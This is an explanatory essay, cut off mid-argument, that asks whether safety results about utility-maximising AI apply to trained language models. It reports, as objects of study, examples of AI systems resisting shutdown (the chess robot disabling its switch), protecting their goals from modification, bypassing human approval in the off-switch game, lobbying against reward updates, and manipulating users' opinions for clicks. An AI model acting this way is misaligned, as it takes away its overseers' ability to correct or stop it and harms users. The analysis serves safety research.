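# Whether safety analyses that assume a utility-maximising AI system apply to trained systems

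## What do these analyses assume about an AI system?

Much of the theory of AI safety is about an idealised machine called a utility maximiser, which always picks the action with the highest expected value of one fixed function. The analyst writes down the function, assumes that a machine maximises it, and works out what the machine would do, such as resist shutdown, gather resources or defer to its operators. The function is a stipulated objective, which a real system may or may not maximise.

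The AI systems in wide use in 2026 are trained. Developers use data and rewards to adjust the parameters of a neural network, and this adjustment produces the system's behaviour. They do not write a goal into the network for it to maximise, so researchers have to find out what the finished system pursues, if anything. A sound proof about utility maximisers may therefore not establish how a given chatbot will behave.

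### Choosing by expected utility

The standard model of a rational agent comes from economics. It starts with a set of possible outcomes and a utility function u, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for better. The agent's beliefs supply p(o | a), the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o),

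where the sum runs over all outcomes.

A chess-playing robot might have as its utility the number of games it will win this month. If it does nothing, it expects a 50% chance that its operator will switch it off and it will win no more games, and a 50% chance that it will stay on and win 100. The expected utility of doing nothing is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. Disabling the switch would take time in which the robot could have won 5 games, leaving 95 certain wins. Since 95 is more than 50, a utility maximiser disables the switch.

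That utility function doesn't include survival, which matters only because a robot that is off wins no games. The result also depends on the robot's beliefs. If the robot believes there is a 2% chance of shutdown, doing nothing has an expected utility of 98, and it leaves the switch alone. The utility function matters too. If every outcome in which the robot defies its operator has a utility of −1,000, the robot leaves the switch alone however likely shutdown is.

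Most systems of interest act many times over, and the usual mathematical description of that is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent also receives a reward r, which is a number. A policy maps each state to an action or to a probability of each action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that come later, so that the total from one run is

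G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An optimal policy maximises the expected value of G, which takes the place of utility in the single choice. The discount factor γ matters a good deal for arguments about shutdown, because two machines with the same reward function but different discount factors can lose very different amounts by being switched off. For example, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

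An optimal policy is defined relative to a reward function. The definition does not establish whether a training run ever reaches such a policy.

### From the goal to the behaviour

The chess robot, though not the numbers, comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Omohundro used it to argue that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm. He defined "drives" as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and argued that a sufficiently advanced system will have drives to improve itself, turn its goals into an explicit utility function, protect that function from modification, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources.

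In the transcript of his conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro began by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He added that he did not care whether engineers built it from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Much of the argument's apparent generality comes from this definition, which excludes systems without a goal. But the expected utility theorem gave him a reason to expect capable systems to end up as utility maximisers. It is one of the "coherence theorems", according to which an agent that departs from expected utility maximisation is open to exploitation.

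The talk also shows that the robot's behaviour depends heavily on its exact utility function, which the analyst chooses. The robot will have some internal register that counts the games it has won. If its utility is the value of that register, it can skip the chess and increase the count directly. If its utility depends on games won in the world, changing the register would not increase its utility.

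In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the case for self-protection to roughly the claim that if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, then it should try to stay on. Like many results in the field, this argument draws a conclusion about behaviour from a premise about the motive (the system maximises U) and a premise about the world (staying on raises the expected value of U). In the 2% case above, the premise about the world is false. The argument does not support the premise about the motive, which the analyst simply assumes.

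In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) tried to predict an agent's behaviour with much less information about its goal. His orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so a highly intelligent system might in principle aim only to count grains of sand. His second thesis, instrumental convergence, implies that advanced systems would still be partly predictable. It holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one such aim, because an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists. It can also do more if it still has the goal, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to its final goals.

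Bostrom allowed exceptions to this second point. For example, an agent might rewrite its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or drop part of its utility function because storing it takes more resources than it is worth. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to file a tax return, even though filing one serves most of their purposes.

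Bostrom described three ways to predict what a superintelligent system will pursue. If we trust that its designers succeeded in giving it the goal they chose, we can predict from that goal. If the system is a copy of a human brain, we can predict from the human it was copied from. We can also use convergent instrumental reasons, which are reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals under many different final goals. These may allow some predictions even when the system's final goals are almost unknown, but they assume that it has a final goal and acts on its reasoning about how to achieve it. The argument that a system will try to preserve itself also assumes that its goal extends some way into the future.

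Neither argument includes an account of how an AI system would acquire a goal. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) criticised most writing in this tradition for relying on abstract concepts from classical AI without grounding them in the techniques of modern machine learning. The idea of "the goal" is hard to apply to systems trained with those techniques.

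### What developers write down when they train a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts programs built from hand-written instructions with neural networks, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights (the strengths of the internal connections) when the network makes mistakes. Developers do this in stages, each with its own target, and the targets concern different things.

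In pretraining, the algorithm raises the probability that the network gives to each token that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes text prediction as the only training objective of the resulting "base model". This objective is mathematically exact, but it scores predictions about text, whereas a utility function over outcomes ranks states of the world. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, gives the example that a base model asked for the capital of France may respond with more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in the training text.

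Many developers now add a stage of "mid-training" on selected mathematics, science and code. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this stage prepares the model for reinforcement learning by instilling habits such as checking and backtracking. The guide reports that in one case the same reinforcement-learning recipe greatly improved reasoning in Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models, which had lacked this preparation. The result of training therefore depends on more than the reward function.

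Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses, and the algorithm raises the probability of those responses. This turns a model that continues text into one that answers. The developers' goals are implicit in the examples they choose, which the network learns to imitate.

A reward enters training only with reinforcement learning. The model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader is usually a reward model, another network that developers have trained on thousands of ranked comparisons between responses. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, shows how much the reward can differ from what developers want. The developers wanted concise, helpful and harmless responses. They optimised the raw score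 of an open reward model as a proxy for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used length as a proxy for concision by reducing positive scores for over-long responses.

Developers do not need a learned judge when a program can check the result, either by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on a piece of code. Verma remarks that nobody can flatter such a grader, but that it may check the wrong thing. In one of his runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the actual exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

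Developers do not always apply these stages in this order, and they sometimes skip some of them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models. The developers applied supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning in three of them, used fine-tuning without reinforcement learning in two, and did not fine-tune the smallest. An argument that starts from "the reward the model was trained on" would not apply to some of these models, because they had no such reward.

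After training, developers build AI agents by connecting a model to tools such as a browser and a memory, and users often specify the agent's goal in natural language, as Bengio and colleagues note. An instruction such as "Find me the cheapest flight to Lisbon" is a goal in the everyday sense, but the network processes it as input, like any other text. How the network responds depends on the weights that training produced.

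### Four things called "the objective"

The word "objective" can refer to at least four things, and it is easy to switch between them mid-argument. It can mean what the designers want, or it can mean the training reward, which is the number that the training process assigns to behaviour and uses to adjust the policy. It can also mean a learned goal, which is an outcome that the trained system represents and steers towards, if there is one. Finally, it can mean the goal that a user types into a prompt.

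The learned goal is the hardest to identify. Ngo and colleagues say a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Some designs have separate parts for this. The agent PlaNet, for example, generates many candidate action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and estimates the reward of each with a learned reward model. If that reward model has learned a robust representation of desirable outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. A single network that maps inputs straight to actions has no such separate parts, but it could still represent outcomes and plans somewhere in its weights. Ngo and colleagues called the extent to which existing networks do so an important open question.

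*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker notion of a goal, which can be applied without examining the system's internals. Behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if the system performs the corresponding task well there. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire it. The same behaviour can also be consistent with several goals at once, and a well-known video game experiment depends on this.

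### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to play CoinRun, a game in which a figure starts at the left of the screen and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. A program generated widely varying levels but always placed the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

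After training the agent, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent handled the obstacles as competently as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The designers wanted an agent that fetches the coin and rewarded it for exactly that, so the reward was not at fault. But on the training levels, going right always earned the same reward as getting the coin, and the agent learned to go right, which worked badly on the new levels. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its capabilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. If the agent had merely got stuck, that would have been a failure of capability. An analyst who assumed that the agent maximises its reward would have predicted its behaviour well on the training levels and badly on the new ones.

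Saying that the agent's real goal was to go right would be another stipulation, because the part that chose its actions and the part that valued its situations had learned different substitutes for the coin. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was going right or heading for the wall. The agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But their training method also used a "critic", a component that estimates how much reward is still to come, and the critic's estimates peaked just in front of the wall.

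It is also not quite clear that the agent gave the coin no weight. In a later study of the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's score is weak evidence of a half-learned goal, because an agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. According to the study, the small difference could plausibly have come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. The original researchers also found that the agent went for the coin far more reliably when coins were randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels.

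"Go right" only describes what the agent did. Langosco and colleagues stated that their work did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, in which a network learns an optimisation process of its own, and learned reflexes might produce the same run to the right. A game-playing agent is also very different from a language model. But the experiment does show that someone can fully know both what the designers wanted and the reward function, and still not know what the trained system will pursue.

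Analyses of utility maximisers assume that we know what the system is trying to do. Some of their conclusions may be motive-independent, meaning that they hold whatever a system is trying to do, even if it is trying to do nothing. Others are motive-dependent and hold for a real system only if it has the motive the analyst assumed. Applying these analyses to a real system therefore requires working out which conclusions depend on the motive and when there are good grounds to assume it.

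## Which conclusions hold if the assumed motive is false?

A result about a utility maximiser usually has the form "if a system maximises U in circumstances C, it will do B". If the proof is sound, this is true even if nobody ever builds such a system. To conclude something about a real system, an analyst needs the further premise that the system maximises U, or is similar enough to a system that does.

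If a theorem predicts a behaviour by assuming that a system maximises utility, it gives no reason to expect that behaviour from a system that doesn't, though the behaviour may still occur for other reasons. For example, a robot that maximises the number of chess games it wins might disable its off switch so that it can keep playing. A robot without that goal might leave the switch alone, but it could also break the switch by accidentally driving into it.

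If an account holds $50, a system can't lose more than $50 from it, whatever the system's motive. But the claim that the system won't overspend because overspending lowers its reward depends on its motive. Many results, such as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, hold for a wide class of motives but not all.

### Four uses of an assumed motive

Analysts assume motives for different purposes, and a false assumption does more damage to some of them than to others.

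One purpose of assuming a motive is to predict behaviour. For this, the system only needs to behave as if it had the motive in the situations of interest, whatever happens inside it. The assumption that the CoinRun agent wanted the coin predicted its behaviour well until the researchers moved the coin.

Guaranteeing good behaviour requires much more than predicting most of a system's actions. An analyst who uses an assumed motive to predict actions with 99% accuracy will still get 10,000 wrong in a million. A guarantee requires either that the assumed motive be correct in every situation the guarantee covers, including untested ones, or that there be a proven limit on how wrong it can be.

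An analyst can bound the worst case by assuming a motive known to be false, as long as it is at least as harmful as the real one. For example, a bank might design its vault on the assumption that every visitor wants to rob it. That assumption is false for most visitors, but the vault still protects the money.

Assuming a motive can show that a failure is possible. If someone claims that a design is safe whatever the system's motive, one harmful motive that the design permits is enough to refute the claim. This does not show how likely a real system is to have that motive.

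An analysis that assumes a motive much worse than the real one can give a good worst-case bound while predicting the system's behaviour poorly. It is therefore a mistake to read such an analysis as a forecast, or to reject it because the forecast would be implausible.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth some amount U to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, announcing the action and waiting while the human decides whether to allow it. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know U, and it treats the human's decision as evidence about U.

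Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. If the robot defers, the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the robot chooses to defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, deferring to them is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

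A trained system in this robot's place might instead have learned a fixed value of 2 for the action, and not treat the human's decision as evidence about anything. The human still blocks the action 40% of the time, so the system values deferring at 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 it assigns to acting. It therefore acts without asking, and the human's expected utility falls from 6 to 2.

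Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out this problem themselves. If the robot models the human's decision as a chance event that allows the action with probability p, deferring is worth pU, which is never more than the larger of U and 0. They also proved that when the robot is certain of U, deferring is guaranteed to be optimal only if the human is rational. A human who blocks the action 40% of the time is not rational by the standards of a system that is certain the action is worth 2.

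It may be hard to tell these two systems apart. Both value the action at 2 on average and prefer it to switching off, so they would behave the same in a test that offered only those two options. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, if an agent can't learn more about its reward function, its uncertainty about that function doesn't affect its behaviour. A tester would have to let the system defer to someone who knows more than it does.

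The guarantee also depends on how reliably the human chooses. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, deferring is worth 6 − 10q in the example, and even the robot with the right motive defers only if q is below 0.4. If the robot were 95% sure that the action is good, acting would be worth 9 and deferring 9.5 − 10q, so an error rate above 5% would make it act on its own. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise concludes that a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows that she is irrational. A robot may be right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

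Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a very uncertain robot is bad at choosing which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide.

Some trained systems may not represent the value of the action. A language model might wait for approval only because the assistants in its training examples do. Neither the theorem nor the calculation that gave 1.2 applies to such a model. We would have to study the model to find out whether it defers to everyone, including toddlers, or stops deferring when someone phrases a request in an unusual way.

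### Guarantees that work through the objective

Other safety designs depend on the system maximising the function its designers wrote. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) considered agents whose utility function fully specifies their goals. To let people replace such an agent's reward function without interference from the agent, he added a balancing term that compensates the agent for the change. If the agent expected a total of 100 under the old function and expects 40 under the new one, the term adds 60 at the moment of the switch, so the agent gains nothing by delaying it.

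Holtman tested this in a simulated car factory. The agent starts with a reward function that favours petrol cars, but after six steps the people in the simulation decide they prefer electric cars and update the function. An agent with the balancing term never lobbies against the update, while an agent without it diverts resources into doing so. If that lobbying is effective enough, the update never happens.

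The balancing term works by being part of the sum that the agent maximises. If training had instead produced a system with a learned goal of making petrol cars, the 60 points would not compensate it, because it would not be pursuing points. Holtman listed the effect of adding machine learning as an open question. He later designed a learning agent with the same safety layer, but the proofs still assume an agent that maximises the function its designers supplied.

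Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, allowed for some error in both learning and planning. A corrigible agent is one that accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi's design gives an assistant five separate scores, for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. The assistant maximises a weighted sum

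α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

in which the weights on the safety scores are large enough to override the task.

Suppose the task score runs from −10 to 10 and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. The deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so acting without approval lowers the weighted sum by 2 × 43 = 86 points. By acting, the assistant could gain at most 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for caution and 20 for the task, or 85 in total. An assistant that maximises the weighted sum therefore always waits, however attractive the task is.

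Nayebi then allowed the five scores to be learned approximations and the planning to be imperfect. If each failure loses the assistant many points, an assistant with nearly the highest possible average score can't fail often. With the weights above, Nayebi's bound on the probability of failure in a single step is 7/3 times the total error. The bound is 7% for an error of 0.03, but it exceeds 100% for an error of 0.5 and so provides no guarantee.

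The single-step guarantee depends less on the motive than it appears to. Its premise about planning is that the assistant's average score is close to the maximum, which an assistant could achieve by imitating careful people, without pursuing the score. But the score must be close to the maximum when people use the assistant, not just in training. The guarantee also requires the learned scores to be accurate for every possible history, which is a much stronger requirement than accuracy on a test set.

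The version for many steps has a very restrictive condition. Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible reward in one round and γ is the discount factor. By Nayebi's definitions, the smallest margin is less than α₄, while M is more than 4α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an assistant values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now, so it would suit few tasks that take many steps.

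Nayebi also proved, without assuming anything about motives, that no program can determine for every possible agent and environment whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Given any computer program P, one can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if P eventually stops running. A checker that was right about every agent could therefore be used to determine which programs eventually stop, which Turing proved is impossible. The result leaves open whether someone can verify a particular agent, and Nayebi showed that checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

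### When a bound for one motive covers another

Suppose an analyst proves a limit on the harm that a system with an assumed motive can do. The limit applies to a real system with a different motive only if the real system can do no more harm than the assumed one in the same circumstances. This comparison is easy to get wrong because a ruthless maximiser seems like the most dangerous system an analyst could assume.

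In a simple example, a forbidden shortcut gains a system 10 points. Inspectors catch 5% of shortcuts, and the system loses 1,000 points for each one they catch. The expected penalty for a shortcut is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 points, which exceeds the gain, so a system that maximises points never takes the shortcut. An analyst concludes that there will be no forbidden actions.

A system that errs at random in 1% of its actions will take the shortcut about 100 times in 10,000 actions. Raising the penalty to a million points would not change this, because the system does not respond to the penalty. It does more harm under this penalty than the maximiser does, even though it isn't trying to do anything wrong, so the bound does not apply to it.

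Whether a given trained system responds to a given incentive is an empirical question. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, counts something as an incentive only if the system's policy uses it. In 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks, Su found that incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). This is weak evidence about penalties because the experiment was small, measured task success rather than rule-breaking, and tested the wording of prompts rather than training. Su raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100% by changing the allocation of resources such as computation, at 4.8 times the cost, but extra computation can help a system whether or not it is motivated to get it.

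An analyst who wants a bound on harm that covers every motive can assume that the system chooses the most harmful policy available to it. No other system with the same options and information can do more harm, so the bound also covers a ruthless maximiser, a system that errs at random and a system with no goal. The bound could still fail if the real system has options that the analyst overlooked.

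Physical limits on a system give bounds of this kind. The $50 account is an example, as long as the system has no other money and the bank allows no overdraft. Similarly, a system that has only a copy of a database can't delete the original. These claims depend on premises about the bank and the database, not about the system's motive. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual analysis with no experiments, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a related point about catastrophic risk. They argue that dangerous consequences don't require hostility, and that a system's effects depend on its capabilities, its permissions, how people use it and the safeguards around it.

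### Incentives as paths in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for determining whether a system has a reason to influence something, such as a user's opinions, without working out everything the system will do. The method uses causal influence diagrams, in which one node stands for the system's decision, one or more stand for its utility, and the others stand for relevant features of the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

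Their example is a system that recommends posts and gets its utility from clicks. The choice of posts affects the user's opinions, and the user's opinions affect which posts the user clicks on. The diagram therefore contains the path

posts → opinions → clicks.

Everitt and colleagues defined an instrumental control incentive, which captures the idea that influencing a variable X is a means of getting utility. Take a policy that maximises expected utility. Now imagine that X alone takes the value it would have had if the system had made some other decision d, while everything else stays as it was. Write U_{X_d} for the resulting utility. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

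E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U].

In a causal diagram with a single decision, an incentive to control a variable X exists for some way of filling in the numbers if and only if there is a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. The diagram doesn't establish how strong the incentive is, and the analyst has to know the causal relationships to draw the diagram.

Suppose a user would at first click on 50 of 100 neutral posts but only 40 of 100 inflammatory ones. Over time, the inflammatory posts change the user's opinions, and the user clicks on 80 of them. A system that maximises clicks will choose the inflammatory posts. To remove the path, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the designer reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user. The inflammatory posts then earn 40 and the neutral ones 50, and changing the user's opinions doesn't affect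 the system's reward.

Part of this analysis holds whatever the system's motive. If no path runs from the decision through X to the utility, influencing X can't change the utility by way of X. The proof of this half of the theorem covers any policy, optimal or not. The result concerns the reward and the world, and it means that nobody will reward the system for changing opinions.

The conclusion that the system won't try to change opinions does depend on the motive. The definition of the incentive refers only to optimal policies. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), which presents an earlier version of the method, says that incentives are supposed to predict an agent's behaviour. If developers had first trained the system on real clicks, it might have learned to favour inflammatory posts, and might keep doing so for some time after they changed the reward.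 Someone who looked only at the new diagram would not expect this.

Even an agent with exactly the assumed motive may affect a variable it has no incentive to affect. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy might affect such a variable in a particular way as a side effect, even though the variable has no influence on the utility.

### Removing the incentive but not the harm

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried to remove unwanted incentives by changing what developers train a system to maximise. Some features of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, are easy to manipulate, and it is hard to specify what they should be. A path-specific objective excludes the effects an action has through such a feature. The training process calculates the reward as if the feature had developed in some natural way, unaffected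 by the system's choice.

In one example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary maximiser pushes the person and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

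The difference between trying to cause an outcome and causing it matters once the agent makes mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person by accident. It then takes the short path because the person is already in the river. The researchers also calculated a corrected score that subtracts 11 points for pushing the person. The path-specific agent scores 1 if it makes no mistakes and 0.9 if it acts at random 10% of the time, while the ordinary maximiser scores −1. The path-specific objective greatly improves the score, but it does not protect the person from accidental pushes.

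Farquhar and colleagues call a feature of the world manipulable if deliberate action can easily make it worse, and stable if actions without that aim are unlikely to make it worse. They compare this to the difference between security and safety in computing. Requiring users to type a project's name before deleting it protects against accidents but not against attackers, while a secret password protects against both. Removing an incentive is most useful for features that are manipulable but stable.

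In one experiment, small neural networks recommended articles to simulated users, whose interest in a topic grew whenever they saw an article about it. Networks trained with a path-specific objective changed users' preferences more slowly than networks trained in the ordinary way, and their recommendations were about as accurate. In this case, analysing incentives helped predict what trained networks would do. But preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, and changing the objective can't make a random recommender safer because it has no motive.

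This was a simulation, and the researchers built the drift into it. Stability is also hard to prove in real environments. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalising. A recommender that aimed only to interest this user would radicalise them, even if radicalisation never earned it any reward.

### Catastrophe from a fixed objective

Pessimistic conclusions can also depend on an assumed motive, and those that do need the same scrutiny. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe. In their model, the designer's true reward function is too complicated to write down. The agent knows how the environment works and maximises a proxy for this function.

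Marklund and colleagues compare a robot whose policy is a randomly initialised neural network with a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly initialised reward function. The first will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The second might rearrange the whole world to score highly on its reward function. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the average results of these two. They argue that, to avoid catastrophe, a designer would have to put an impractically large amount of information about human preferences into the proxy reward function. The designer could instead limit the agent's capabilities, and they prove that under their conditions the right limit leads to valuable outcomes.

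Random behaviour is safe in this model but caused 100 forbidden actions in the penalty example. These results are consistent because Marklund and colleagues assume an environment in which an uninformed policy is unlikely to do much damage. That assumption is plausible for a robot on the floor, but it would be false for a system that can do serious harm with a single action.

Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. But the agent in their model chooses the policy that maximises the proxy. To apply the argument to a trained system, we would need reason to think the system maximises some fixed function of outcomes, though not necessarily the one used in training. A learned goal could lead to the same catastrophe if the system maximised it and the goal met the same conditions, including containing too little information about what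 people want.

The table lists the results by how much they require of the motive, starting with the most demanding.

| Result | Use of the motive | What must be true of the real system's motive |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch theorem (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Guarantee | It maximises the human's utility, is uncertain what that is, and treats the human's decision as evidence |
| "Provably corrigible" design (Nayebi) | Guarantee | It maximises the weighted sum of the five scores, or in any case scores close to the maximum wherever people use it |
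| Path-specific objectives (Farquhar and colleagues) | Guarantee that it won't use a feature as a means | It maximises the altered objective; safety also requires the feature to be stable |
| Causal influence diagrams (Everitt and colleagues) | Prediction | It maximises the utility in the diagram; nothing, for the claim that influencing X can't change that utility through X |
| Catastrophe from a fixed objective (Marklund and colleagues) | Showing that a failure is possible, or predicting it | It maximises some fixed function of outcomes that contains too little information about what people want |
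| Limits on what the system can do | Worst-case bound | Nothing |

Theorems on shutdown and power-seeking, which cover many reward functions at once, would also belong near the bottom of the table. Most results there still require the system to maximise something. Omohundro used the coherence theorems to argue that capable systems would tend to do so.

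## Must a capable system maximise a utility function?

If Omohundro was right that sufficiently capable systems become utility maximisers, analysts could assume a utility function for any such system, however developers trained it. His argument relies on a theorem about rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

### The four axioms

The theorem concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome is a lottery with only one entry. The agent's preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

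- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when the chance of C is high enough.
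- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if someone could assign a number to each outcome such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. These numbers are its utility function. One way to find them is to give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, then B has a utility of 0.7. Doubling every number, or adding a million to each, would not change the agent's choices.

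The axioms don't restrict which outcomes the agent prefers. The theorem also gives no reason to think that any real system satisfies the axioms. That takes a separate argument, usually that violating them leaves a system worse off.

### Paying to go in circles

Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates transitivity, and will pay 1 for each swap it prefers. It starts with C and 100 in cash. It pays 1 to swap C for B, 1 to swap B for A, and 1 to swap A for C. It now has C again, but only 97 in cash. A trader could repeat this until the system's money ran out, so the sequence is called a money pump. The system has followed a dominated strategy, which means that another available strategy was better in some respect the system cares about and worse in none. Here, refusing all three trades would have left it with C and 100 in cash.

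The AI safety theorist Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, makes the same point with pizza toppings, and also describes a money pump for people who violate independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. But most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

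u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m),

while the second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), or

0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m).

No utility function satisfies both.

To exploit someone with these preferences, Yudkowsky sets a switch to a guaranteed $1 million and says he will toss a coin. The person gets whatever the switch is set to if the coin lands tails, and nothing if it lands heads. Before the toss, they are choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, they are choosing between a guaranteed $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move it back. They lose one penny on heads and two on tails, and would have lost nothing by leaving the switch alone.

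### From money pumps to advanced AI

Yudkowsky's argument about AI has roughly this form:

1. An agent that nobody can represent as maximising expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in some situations.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies in ways that people can notice.
3. Therefore, a sufficiently advanced AI will look to people as if it has probabilities and a utility function.

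Yudkowsky claimed only that the conclusion was approximately true by default. He accepted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so the machine might go in circles that are too subtle for people to see. He also said that his examples were not proofs, and that the real argument was the complete class theorem, which he didn't know how to present simply.

The conclusion describes the AI's outward behaviour. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If Robert spends $1,000,000 on a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved two more lives and kept $900,000. To avoid mistakes like this, he has to act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he never thinks of a price and finds the idea offensive.

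Yudkowsky assumes that Robert wants to save lives and derives consistent trade-offs from that goal. He says that logic alone can't establish that Robert wants this. To apply the argument to an AI system, we would likewise need to know that it wants something.

### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah, later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, argued that the conclusion is empty because every possible system maximises some utility function. Take any policy π. Define a history as the full record of what a system observed and did, and let

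U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is one that π would take, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π always gets a utility of 1. No policy can do better, so the system maximises expected utility.

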